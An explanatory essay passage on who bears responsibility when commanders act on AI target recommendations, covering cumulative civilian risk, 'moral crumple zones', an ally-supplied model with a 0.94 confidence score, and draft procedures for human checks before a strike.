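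A commander's knowledge can also grow during a campaign. The commander may have had no reason to expect the first strike on a fuel tanker, but once the strike report arrives, a second launch with the same settings over the same road is much harder to excuse. If each launch carries a 5% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, the chance that at least one of thirty launches will do so is 79%. The commander would then know that a mistake was likely somewhere in the campaign, though not in any particular attack. It is unclear how a criminal court would treat that knowledge.

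Devitt adds that commanders are morally responsible only if they are free to decide, know the circumstances and can act on that knowledge. A commander who receives only the information that supports somebody else's plan does not meet these conditions. Devitt also warns of the "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled. If testers knew about a fault and nobody told the commander, punishing the commander would do little to prevent the next accident. The state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

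### An ally's recommendation

The article on The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation at 2:47 a.m. An ally supplied the AI model, and the ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent sixteen hours building the case. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are operating to the ally's standard or Australia's.

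Australian commanders are bound by Australian law and rules of engagement, whoever built the tool. In practice, according to the article, they work to whatever standard the ally has built into it, because published Australian doctrine has not set one. Adopting an ally's wording would not help much. British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but neither phrase specifies what a commander should check in ninety seconds.

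The confidence score may be a bigger problem than the choice of formula. In Devitt's example, a sensor reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the objects in view are cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The score measures how well the object fits the model, and the commander may not know whether anyone has tested that model on similar targets.

Several of the article's draft procedures address this. The operator would read out the model's name, its confidence score and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. Some strikes would need a second person's approval. The legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. This is probably the most useful check because it requires a second source.

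Staff would also flag recommendations that came from an ally, from a recently updated model or from data of unknown origin. A flagged strike could still go ahead, but it would require more documentation and a later review. The flag could also have legal consequences, because a commander who had seen it could hardly claim to have had no warning. Some staff might hesitate to raise one for that reason. If staff flagged every recommendation from an ally, commanders might soon stop noticing the flags.

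The article ends with a reminder that commanders can refuse a strike. If only the ally's model supports the strike and no troops are in immediate danger, refusing is the safer decision.
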